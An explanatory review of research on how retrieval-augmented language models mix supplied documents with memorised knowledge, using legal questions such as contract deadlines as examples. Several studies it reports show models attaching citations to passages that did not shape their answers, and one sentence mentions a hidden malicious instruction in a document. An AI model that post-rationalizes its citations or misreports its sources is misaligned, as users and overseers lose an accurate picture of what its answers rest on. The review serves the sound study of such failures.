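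Human technical advisers don't have to work only from documents either. Under the provisions on Japanese Law Translation, they give explanations "based on the adviser's expert knowledge", much of which is presumably in their heads. The safeguards apply to the person and the procedure instead. The court hears the parties' opinions before it chooses an adviser, either party can challenge the choice, and the court must end the adviser's participation if both parties ask. The adviser gives the explanation orally or in writing at a court date. A language model cannot give a reliable account of its training, as a doctor can of a career, so it makes some sense to require the model to work from documents. But parties are protected against a mistaken adviser partly because they can object, and a RAG system would need a procedure for objections too.

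The group presented the proposal at a workshop in 2025. It suggests either instructing the model to keep to the documents or adding a step that checks each sentence against them. The group left the detailed methods, the implementation and the experiments to future work, so the proposal does not show how well either approach would keep the model from using its memory.

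## How language models mix supplied documents with memory

The Japanese proposal for medical cases would not allow a system to answer from memory. Researchers have found that how closely models keep to supplied documents depends on what the documents contain, what the model's memory contains, and whether the two agree.

### Four situations

Suppose the company with the defective machine asks again how long it has to sue. The answer may be only in the contract, for example an unusual deadline of fourteen months. The model can use that deadline, or it can overlook the clause and give a more common period.

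If the contract has no deadline, the answer may be only in the model's memory, such as New York's four-year deadline. The model can say that the contract sets no deadline, give the four-year one, or do both. It may also fail to recall something it would have stated without an uploaded document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment in which six models dropped their learned answers in over 60% of cases when a passage, even an irrelevant one, came before the question.

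The contract may instead state the same four-year period as the statute. The answer will then probably be "four years" whether the model relied on the document or on its memory.

Finally, the contract may set a period of one year while the model's memory has four. The model can follow either source or report both. Reporting both would help the company most, because the company could then check whether the shorter period is valid.

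An answer can also need both sources. If the model adds four years from memory to the delivery date in the contract, it gets a deadline that neither source contains. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture (Augenstein, 2025), describes research on such combinations, but most experiments concern conflicts between the document and the model's memory. Researchers create these conflicts deliberately because they show which source an answer came from. According to Augenstein, conflicts are rare in the documents that systems actually retrieve, and artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document.

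To create a conflict between a document and a model's memory, researchers must first find out what the memory contains. *ReCon* (2026) asks each question without documents and compares the answer with the correct one. This must be repeated for every model. A single answer may be a lucky guess, so *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts a belief as part of a model's memory only if the model gives the same answer to several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative.

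### Memory, user and document

A user who uploads a contract may also suggest an answer, such as "I think we have two years". In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families respond when the model's memory, a user and a document each suggest an answer. They used multiple-choice questions from two datasets, one on everyday knowledge and one on school mathematics.

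Each question came in thirteen versions. One had no assertion. Four had a single assertion, right or wrong, from either a user or a document. The other eight had one assertion from each, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. The wording stayed much the same whether the prompt attributed an assertion to the user or to a document, so a difference in the results should come from the attribution.

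Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to each model's results on each dataset:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + m·M + u₁·U + u₂·U⁺ + d₁·D + d₂·D⁺*

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. M is 1 if the model answered correctly without help and 0 if it did not. U is 1 if the user asserts an answer, and U⁺ is 1 if that answer is also correct. D and D⁺ are defined the same way for the document. The regression estimates the coefficients, which give an odds ratio for each source: exp(m) for memory, exp(u₁ + u₂) for the user and exp(d₁ + d₂) for the document. A source's share of influence is its odds ratio divided by the sum of all three.

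For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, the odds ratios were about 70 for memory, 8 for the user and 10.5 for the document. Memory's share of the total was 70 / 88.5, or 79%.

Across the 54 combinations of the 27 models and two datasets, memory's share averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, and exceeded half in 21 combinations. It was only 7% for the smallest Llama 3 model on the mathematics problems, most of which that model could not solve unaided. Documents had more influence than users in 39 combinations. The ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 0.9 and ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model to 1.55 for a large Llama model. Li and colleagues also compared models before and after the later stages of training and found that these stages shifted influence towards documents.

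A share of 44% does not mean that 44% of answers came from memory. The odds ratio for memory compares a model that was right unaided with one that was wrong, while the odds ratio for a document compares a correct document with no document. The share therefore leaves out the damage a wrong document does. M also partly measures how easy the question is, and on a mathematics problem "memory" mostly means the ability to calculate.

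By simpler counts in the same study, most of the models accepted outside information fairly indiscriminately, even though memory had the largest average influence in the regression. When a user or a document contradicted a correct answer, the models on average kept their answer only 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the source and dataset. When their own answer was wrong, they adopted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time.

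Training on examples with right and wrong assertions made one Qwen3 model much harder to mislead. It kept 67% of its correct answers, up from 18%, but accepted only 65% of valid corrections, down from 92%. That would be a poor tradeoff for a system that reads contracts, where the document should usually override the model's memory.

### Newer models and false documents

Jeripity Venkata tested more recent models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. A typical question asked who directed a film, and the "document" was a single sentence naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two columns come from a follow-up with 100 questions.

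| Model | False document alone (%) | After the model has answered (%) | Told to use only the document (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

In the second column, the model had answered from memory earlier in the conversation. The same would be true if the company asked about the deadline, got the answer "four years", and only then uploaded an annex that says one year. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer 71% of the time for the best-known subjects and 95% of the time for obscure ones. The prompt also included a notice that a new source contradicted the earlier answer, which may have made the models less likely to switch.

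Without a document, GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right and DeepSeek V3 only 40%, so in many of these cases the false sentence replaced an answer that was already wrong.

Sun and colleagues found that an instruction to use only the document is not enough, although the 100% column suggests it is. They gave models whole passages and told them to answer from the passage alone, even if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than when the two agreed. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge failed too. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory and 34% of the time when the passage contradicted it in a plausible way.

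The two studies used different models, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. A sentence that names the director needs no interpretation. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the model often had to paraphrase or infer, and conflicts did little harm when it only had to copy a sentence. If the tasks do explain the difference, the instruction should work well for a clause that says "the buyer must sue within one year" and less well for a deadline that depends on three clauses and a definition.

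Augenstein reports that models were less willing to accept a document's version of facts that change over time than its version of facts that never change. This is a further problem for anyone who uses retrieval to keep up with the law, because the document matters most when lawmakers have just changed something, such as a deadline. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but the questions in that study were mostly about facts that stay the same.

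### Answers that go beyond the retrieved text

Retrieval reduced hallucinations, a model's false or unsupported statements, but did not eliminate them in a test of legal research tools. Companies that sell such tools had once presented retrieval as a cure, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put over 200 legal questions to the tools and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

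In one example, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In another, a user assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and the tool failed to point out that she had joined it.

The article appeared in a journal in 2025, but LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) points out that the tools dated from May 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly cited a source as supporting it. They classed an answer as incomplete if it made a true statement without a source, so the hallucination figures do not measure outside claims.

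*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models, the newest being GPT-5. The systems answered 317 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code. Software split every answer into separate claims and checked each one.

Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. GPT-5 with a keyword search did best overall, with 20% on the GDPR and 8% on the civil code. The GDPR figure reached 20% even though only 1.5% of claims were hallucinated, because the average answer made about 18 claims. Half of the affected answers had just one hallucinated claim, which a reader who checked only a few sentences would probably miss.

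A disclosure rule would have to cover correct claims that the retrieved passages don't support, as well as hallucinations. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares each claim with the retrieved passages and with a reference answer. If neither supports the claim, it counts as a hallucination. If only the reference answer supports it, it counts as "self-knowledge", meaning that the model got it right without help from the passages. When GPT-5 worked with a search that matches meanings instead of keywords, 5.6% of its claims about the GDPR were hallucinations and another 8.6% were self-knowledge. About one claim in seven therefore went beyond the retrieved text, and most of those were correct.

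The four-year deadline would count as self-knowledge if the reference answer mentioned it and as a hallucination if it didn't, even though the deadline is true either way.

The checking software makes mistakes too. Das and colleagues compared its verdicts with a legal expert's. On the GDPR, it correctly identified 72% of the claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted, but about a third of the claims it put in that category did not belong there. It did far worse on contradictions, catching one of the seven the expert found and raising nearly forty false alarms. Rates as low as 1.5% are therefore rough estimates.

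When a language model checks answers against a document, its own memory can also interfere. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers that were supposed to follow a passage. One passage said people can treat most toothaches at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer repeated this faithfully, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The medical judgment was sensible, but the grade didn't measure whether the answer followed the passage.

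Das and colleagues repeated their test of legal systems with 142 questions written by a legal expert, and concluded that the main patterns held. But the ranking of systems changed enough that a company relying on the first one could easily have chosen badly. GPT-5 with keyword search had been the best system on the civil code, with hallucinations in 8% of answers. On the expert's questions this rose to 34%, which tied it for second worst of the six systems in that test.

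Systems often mishandled questions that contained a false assumption. When asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require, many systems accepted the assumption. In such cases the outside claim comes from the user, and the answer makes it look as if the law confirms it.

### Training a model without names

Disclosure accepts that models will add things from memory. The alternative is a model with as little as possible to add. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to build one by removing names from the training text:

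1. Software finds the names of people, places, companies, laws and so on in each training document. Dates and numbers stay.
2. It replaces each name with a placeholder, and uses the same placeholder whenever that name recurs in the document. In another document, the placeholder can stand for someone else.
3. The model trains from scratch on the altered text. A sentence that begins "Person74 was born in" still teaches grammar, but there is no lasting connection between a person and a birthplace to memorise.
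4. When somebody uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and documents in the same way. It puts the real names back into the answer.

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same size on the same text with the names left in. Removing the names nearly eliminated factual recall. On one set of questions asked without documents, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.7% when trained without the names, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary model.

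The models without names did better when they had documents. In a test with passages from a Wikipedia search, the score rose from 35.7 to 44.9 on a standard set of factual questions (a relative gain of 26%) and from 52.8 to 63.4 on trivia (20%). The gain on a fact-checking task was only 6%. The models also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of the factual questions instead of 11%.

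The models still made unsupported statements. When they could decide whether to search, the rate of unsupported answers on the factual questions fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. A model with almost nothing to recall can still guess or misread a passage, so exclusion doesn't remove the need to check answers against the documents.

This method is also hard to apply to existing models. When Cohen and colleagues took an ordinary model and continued its training on text without names, its score without documents fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The full effect required training a model this way from the beginning. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and they trained on at most 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tiny by commercial standards. They say it is an open question whether the benefits would persist at a much larger scale.

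Early results suggest that such a model keeps the background knowledge it needs to read a document, but this is harder to establish. The models without names scored higher on three tests of common sense, including one about how physical objects behave, and slightly higher on average in a set of language tests. But Cohen and colleagues supplied the necessary context in the common-sense tests and trained the models on similar questions first, so the scores do not show how much the models understood without that help.

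Removing names is also only a rough way to separate facts from background knowledge. Much of the knowledge in Davis's "car" example would survive, because people can describe engines and tyres without naming anyone, and so would the meaning of "delivery". But reading a contract sometimes requires knowledge about names. If a clause forbids the buyer to take the machine out of the European Union, and another document shows that the machine is in Rotterdam, checking compliance requires knowing that Rotterdam is in the Netherlands and that the Netherlands is in the Union. With placeholders, the model could work out only that the machine is in some place. The Illinois court relied on the same kind of knowledge when it worked out that a witness meant an address in Chicago. Magesh and colleagues note that legal documents rely on "an immense amount of background knowledge" because lawyers write them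 for other lawyers.

The method would also leave some outside claims in place. Legal texts often state that a buyer has four years to sue over defective goods. Removing the names from such a sentence deletes the state and the title of the statute but keeps the four years. A large enough model could presumably still learn that four years is the usual period and give the company that deadline, without being able to connect it to New York. The deadline would be as unsupported as before, and the model could no longer name the law the company should check.

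## Whether a citation shows what the answer was based on

Most companies will use an ordinary model that can still draw on what it learned in training, and rely on citations to see where its answers came from. A reader can check whether a cited passage supports a claim, but researchers have to change what the model reads or examine its internal computation to find out whether it used the passage.

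### A perfect score from memory

Ishihara and colleagues suggest using a faithfulness score, which is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) illustrates it with a question about aspirin's side effects. The retrieved passage lists stomach irritation, bleeding, kidney problems at high doses and, rarely, allergic reactions. Suppose a system answers that aspirin can irritate the stomach, cause bleeding, harm the kidneys at high doses and cause ringing in the ears. The passage supports three of the four claims, so the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, even though the claim about ringing is also true. If the answer mentions allergic reactions instead of ringing, the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. But a perfect score does not show that the model used the passage, because almost any language model could list these side effects from memory.

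The score can also penalise a system for saying that information is missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a test in which the Ragas software rated all twenty hand-labelled answers below 1, including five that the author judged free of added claims. Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. That is reasonable for a measure of whether an answer stays within its documents, but a company that chose a system by this score might get one that never mentions that a contract lacks a deadline.

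### Right for the wrong reason

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. (So "faithfulness" in the score means support alone, while a faithful citation requires support and use.)

In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One of its documents states this, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead answers from its training and then finds a document that agrees, it may produce the same sentence with the same citation. Attaching a citation to an answer it did not shape is called post-rationalization. A reader can notice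 a problem only if the model cites the document about nightlife.

Systems that look for citations after the answer is complete always choose them in this way, although the passages may have shaped the answer too. Wallat and colleagues were more interested in models that write their own citations as they go, because those citations at least could be faithful. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to a document should not change which document a faithful citation points to, and tested this with a planting probe:

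1. The model answers a question from several documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from a cited statement and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

The phrases were fragments such as "Emperor penguin", which are uninformative on their own. The model was Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to give grounded answers. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

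These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers in which the old phrase reappeared. Wallat and colleagues also did not report how often the model would have cited the same documents with nothing planted in them.

### Four words in a Batman story

Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question. They told it to answer only from the passages and to end each sentence with exactly one citation.

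Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him that confirms this. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The summary had not mentioned Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

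They chose the words mechanically, by taking the four consecutive words of the sentence with the most letters. To separate the effect of the planted words from everything else, they compared each result with a control, which was the same input without those words:

*attributable rate = share of citations to the passage with the words planted − share without them*

The test had three variants, which differed in where the words went. The table shows the results for Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer.

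| Where the planted words went | Passage cited with the words (%) | Passage cited without them (%) | Attributable rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 |
| A passage swapped in from another question | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 |
| A passage that the answer had cited for another sentence | 84.1 | 100 | −15.9 |

For an uncited passage, the control result must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and because the software always picked the likeliest next word, it would produce the original answer again, which did not cite the passage for the sentence in question. Khan and Bhuyan did have to run the control for a passage from another question, and across all the models and datasets they tested, that unrelated passage was cited in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

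The 84.1% in the last row and the equivalent figures on the four datasets, which ranged from 79% to 90%, are an artefact of how the researchers selected the passages and counted the citations. Suppose an answer cites one passage for a film's director and another for its lead actor. If the researchers plant the actor's name in the passage about the director, the new answer may still cite that passage for the director. The original answer already cited every passage used in this variant, so the control rate was 100%, and planting the words lowered the rate. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that the words came from, the control rate fell to nearly zero and 11% to 20% of citations moved. Most of those figures are based on few questions.

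Their main measure was the variant with uncited passages. On the three question sets based on Wikipedia, its attributable rate was 14.0% (NQ), 9.1% (QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers) and 14.8% (HAGRID). On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, it was 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions, though on QAMPARI it is closer to one in eleven. They could not tell whether RAGTruth's rate was lower because of its different passages or its longer answers. These rates may not apply to contracts.

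The control is zero in this variant, so it does not explain why 14% is so much lower than the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for uncited documents. The studies differed in their models, choice of words and way of counting. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They found that the words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, because the model had written them the first time.

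### Training for correct answers

Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to search for information. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained this way, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, also steps in its search, but not citations.

This training measurably improved the citations of only one model, on one dataset. The attributable rates of Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search's rate was higher than the original model's on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 5.9% and the original model's was 2.9%.

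The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. Every model also received the same five passages, and the agents could not search, although they had been trained to. Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words. This would probably make a model harder to fool with fragments, but its citations might still be unfaithful, because the model could answer from memory and cite a passage that supports the answer.

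### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger example, the citation evidently depended on which passages contained certain words. But the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and looked for matching words only when it had to write the citation. In that case, the answer was based on the documents, but the citation pointed to the wrong one. Or the model may have remembered the film and used no passage. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

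A citation that stays where it was does not prove much either, because a model that answered from memory might still cite the article about Ledger as the best match. So 14% is not an estimate of the share of unfaithful citations, which could be higher or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model might cite the altered passage because it was following its instructions to answer from the passages, one of which did contain the planted words. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this was plausible. This explanation seems rather weak for the cartoon summary, where the added text breaks off before it mentions a role.

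Changing the fact itself is a more direct way to find out what shaped an answer. Abbas and colleagues took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967, so it had followed the passages. When they put 1866 into passages about the Seljuk Empire, the model correctly answered that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of the passages, even though the date clearly hadn't come from them.

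By this test, six small open models drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their classifiable claims from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. A missing citation would therefore be an unreliable sign that a model had used its memory.

The rate depends a good deal on how the researchers edit the passages. At first Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the titles, so a model could still read the true date there. Fixing this lowered the rate for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 18.7% to 8.2%. Larger date changes also raised that model's rate, from 4.6% when dates were moved by two to five years to 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and it might have used the passage if the date had been right. The test therefore measures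 how the model handles a contradiction, and its behaviour with the original passages may have been different.

The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes gave a more useful answer by warning that the source might be wrong. For example, when the passages dated the last season of a television show to 2029, it gave that date but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its cases, its answers gave both dates and disputed the source.

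Abbas and colleagues also tried four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. None could usefully distinguish claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it remembers. That explanation works for ordinary documents, where a correct memory and a correct passage agree. But in the experiment the passages contradicted the model's memory, so a competent checker should have caught the answer about the Seljuk Empire. The result mainly seems to show that the checkers were bad at detecting a wrong date. Das and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their legal test, where the software caught one contradiction in seven.

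### Looking inside a model as it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, a study from June 2026, tried to find out which parts of a model decide whether to add a citation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. The model answered each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. Its instructions were to cite the document only if the information came from there, so in this test the citation was also the model's own report of its source.

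Their method, activation patching, copies some of the internal values from one run into the other. They then measured how much more strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop:

*effect = (patched run − irrelevant-document run) ÷ (relevant-document run − irrelevant-document run)*

For example, suppose the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's values from the first run into the second raises the second run's preference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the component restores half of the difference.

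The decision to cite depended on many components, and heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The question contained the word "Uganda" in both runs, but the model's internal values at that word differed depending on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Copying those values from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential.

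Van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations without changing the answers much. When the model had wrongly left out a citation, amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored it more than 90% of the time, with a negligible effect on answer accuracy. Weakening a more strictly selected set of components removed nine of thirteen unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

This suggests that citing may run partly in parallel with answering, which would explain how a citation could change while the answer stayed the same. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not establish how much the two processes overlap. They studied one fairly small model, mostly with a single short document. The model that changed its citation to the Batman cartoon was a different one and had to choose between five passages.

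Matching names was also an unusually good strategy in this experiment, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A model could cite correctly just by checking whether the document mentioned Uganda. A harder test would use a document that gives Uganda's population but not its capital. A model that cited that document for "Kampala" would be making the same mistake as one that cites a document about Berlin's nightlife for the capital of Germany.

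### Removing a passage

Context ablation works on the documents instead. It deletes part of the supplied text and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use it for what they call contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement. They contrast this with corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. The effect of one passage is

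*drop = log p(answer with all passages) − log p(answer without this passage)*

Suppose a clause in a contract sets an unusual deadline of fourteen months, and the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.9. Deleting the clause might lower the probability to 0.01, a drop of about 4.5 in its natural logarithm. If the clause instead repeats the statutory four years, which the model can also give without the contract, deleting it might lower the probability only to 0.8, a drop of about 0.1.

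Testing every sentence separately takes a run for each one. ContextCite instead deletes random selections of sentences, usually 32 times, and fits a simple linear model that estimates how much each sentence contributed. This still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, though the runs can happen at the same time.

Ablation can find text that influenced an answer without supporting it, which a check of support would miss. If a system misreads a four-week deadline for reporting a defect as a deadline for suing, no passage supports its answer, but deleting the reporting clause should make "four weeks" much less likely. That would show the company what the system had misread. In another test, ContextCite ranked a malicious instruction hidden in a document as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

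A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage but been able to give the same answer without it. The judges in the case about the prisoner's heartburn medicine made a similar argument when they wrote that their internet research had been unnecessary to the outcome. Even if that is true, the websites may have helped persuade them.

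*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studied this problem by training models on a set of cybersecurity documents. The ranking of the most important passages changed after training, although the questions and passages were the same. The researchers also adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to guess which passages came from the training documents and which came from documents the models had not seen. The methods were right about half the time, as random guessing would be.

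That second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct labels recorded whether a passage was in the training documents, and a model can still read and use a passage it was trained on. The changed rankings are better evidence that the scores depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the documents.

Another problem is that documents repeat facts. One question in *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and in another chart and sentence on page 34. Covering the chart on page 7 leaves three other places where the model can find the answer.

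Yuan and colleagues tested four models on questions whose answers appeared in more than one place in a document. Of the questions each model had answered correctly, there were 41% to 56% that it still got right when the standard location was covered, but failed when every copy the researchers had identified was covered. A test that removed only the standard location would have wrongly suggested that these answers did not depend on the document. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, but the same could easily happen with a contract that gives a notice period in a clause and repeats it in a summary. Covering every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact being in the document, but doesn't establish which copy the model used, or therefore whether a citation to the clause is faithful.

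Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out a difficulty with statements that build on earlier ones. Suppose an answer states that delivery took place in March 2023 and then that the deadline is March 2027. The method keeps the first sentence in place while it tests the second, so deleting the delivery date from the documents may hardly affect the deadline, even though the deadline is calculated from that date.

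Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods and found that deleting passages one at a time was only slightly better than chance at identifying claims from memory. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages worked better. Given one claim from memory and one from the documents, this method identified the one from memory about 79% of the time on average. But it mostly detected what the model knew. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the disputed values without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

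*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tries to identify an answer's source from the model's internal values, using a probe, a small program that classifies those values. When the model had memorized the fact and the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. When the passage also contained the memorized fact, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. The 92% figure is easy to check because the passage could not have supplied the answer. The 87.1% figure may well be right, but there is no independent record of which source the model used.

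## Whether a model can report where its answer came from

The company with the defective machine could also ask the system where it got the four years. If the system replies that the deadline came from the contract, it has given a source report, meaning a model's own statement of whether its answer came from the documents or from memory. This is a claim about how the model produced the answer, so it can be true or false whatever the contract contains. A system that misread a deadline for reporting defects as a deadline for suing could truthfully reply that its answer came from the contract. If a system instead recalled New York's four years from memory, and the contract happened to set the same period, that reply would be false even though the contract would support the answer.

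A model writes its source report as it writes everything else, by adding one likely word after another, so the report could be plausible and have little to do with where the answer came from. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested a similar kind of self-report, about grammar, in 21 open models. The researchers measured which of two nearly identical sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and also asked the model which one was better English. The models did well on both tests, but the two methods often gave different answers about particular sentences. A model's replies also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as a copy that the developer had trained from a different random starting point, so the study found no sign that the models had special access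 to their own workings.

Grammar is part of a model's lasting knowledge, though, while a source report is about one answer the model has just given. The computation that produced that answer may have left information that the model can use in the report.

### Three explanations for a source report

Afendulev and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. For each fact, they wrote seven one-sentence documents of four types. The table shows the types for a question about the capital of France, with the answer and source report the researchers expected for each.

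| Document | Expected answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact, naming Paris as France's capital | Paris | "context" |
| A false fact, naming Tokyo instead | Tokyo | "context" |
| An irrelevant fact, about Canada's capital | Paris | "knowledge" |
| A neutral sentence, about melting snow | Paris | "knowledge" |

The researchers tested two OLMo models and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They instructed each model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model for its source and accepted only "context" for the document or "knowledge" for memory.

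Afendulev and colleagues considered three ways a model might arrive at its reply. It might reread the document to check whether the answer is there. It might compare the answer with its stored knowledge and infer that, because "Tokyo" is wrong, it must have come from the document. Or it might rely on something left over from the earlier computation.

A model that only rereads the document is checking whether the document supports the answer, which the user could do too. If it instead compares the answer with its own knowledge, it is making a guess that any well-informed outsider could make. Its report of where the answer came from could add to what the document and the answer already show only if it draws on something left over from the computation that produced the answer.

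### Editing the cache

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every word or piece of a word. When it processes a later word, it compares that word with the earlier keys to find which earlier words are relevant, then draws on their values. The key is a bit like the label on a folder, and the value is like the papers inside. The software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache because recomputing them for every new word would be slow.

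The numbers for a word depend on everything that came before it. "France" in the question has one set of cached numbers after a sentence about Paris and another after a sentence about snow. Two conversations can therefore contain the same question and answer but have different caches. Afendulev and colleagues let the model answer, edited part of the cache, and then asked it where the answer came from. The seven documents for each fact were the same length, so the researchers could copy cached numbers from one conversation to another position by position.

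The researchers first edited the document's part of the cache. In one version of the test, the model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and had answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the part for the sentence about Canada. The model still gave "context" as its source, although it could quote the sentence about Canada when asked. In the reverse test, they inserted a document that named Paris after the model had answered "Paris" from memory, and the model still replied "knowledge". None of these edits changed any source report in the four models, so rereading the document cannot fully explain the reports.

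Next they left the document alone and replaced the cached numbers for the question and the answer with those from another conversation. Both conversations in a pair had the answer "Paris", but in one the model had read the true fact and in the other it had read the sentence about snow. Every source report now matched the conversation that the transplanted numbers came from. With the numbers from the snow conversation, the model replied "knowledge" even though its input still contained a document naming Paris. Transplants between conversations with the same type of document did not change the reports. The answer was always "Paris", so the change could not have come from the model comparing the answer with its own knowledge either.

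The effect depended on transplanting the question and the answer together. In the larger Qwen model, the researchers transplanted only the question's numbers between conversations with false documents and conversations with irrelevant ones. Transplanting in one direction changed 14% of source reports, while transplanting in the other changed all of them.

The results were almost as clear with whole Wikipedia paragraphs. At least 98.4% of "context" replies stayed the same when the document changed, and at least 97.2% of source reports followed the transplant.

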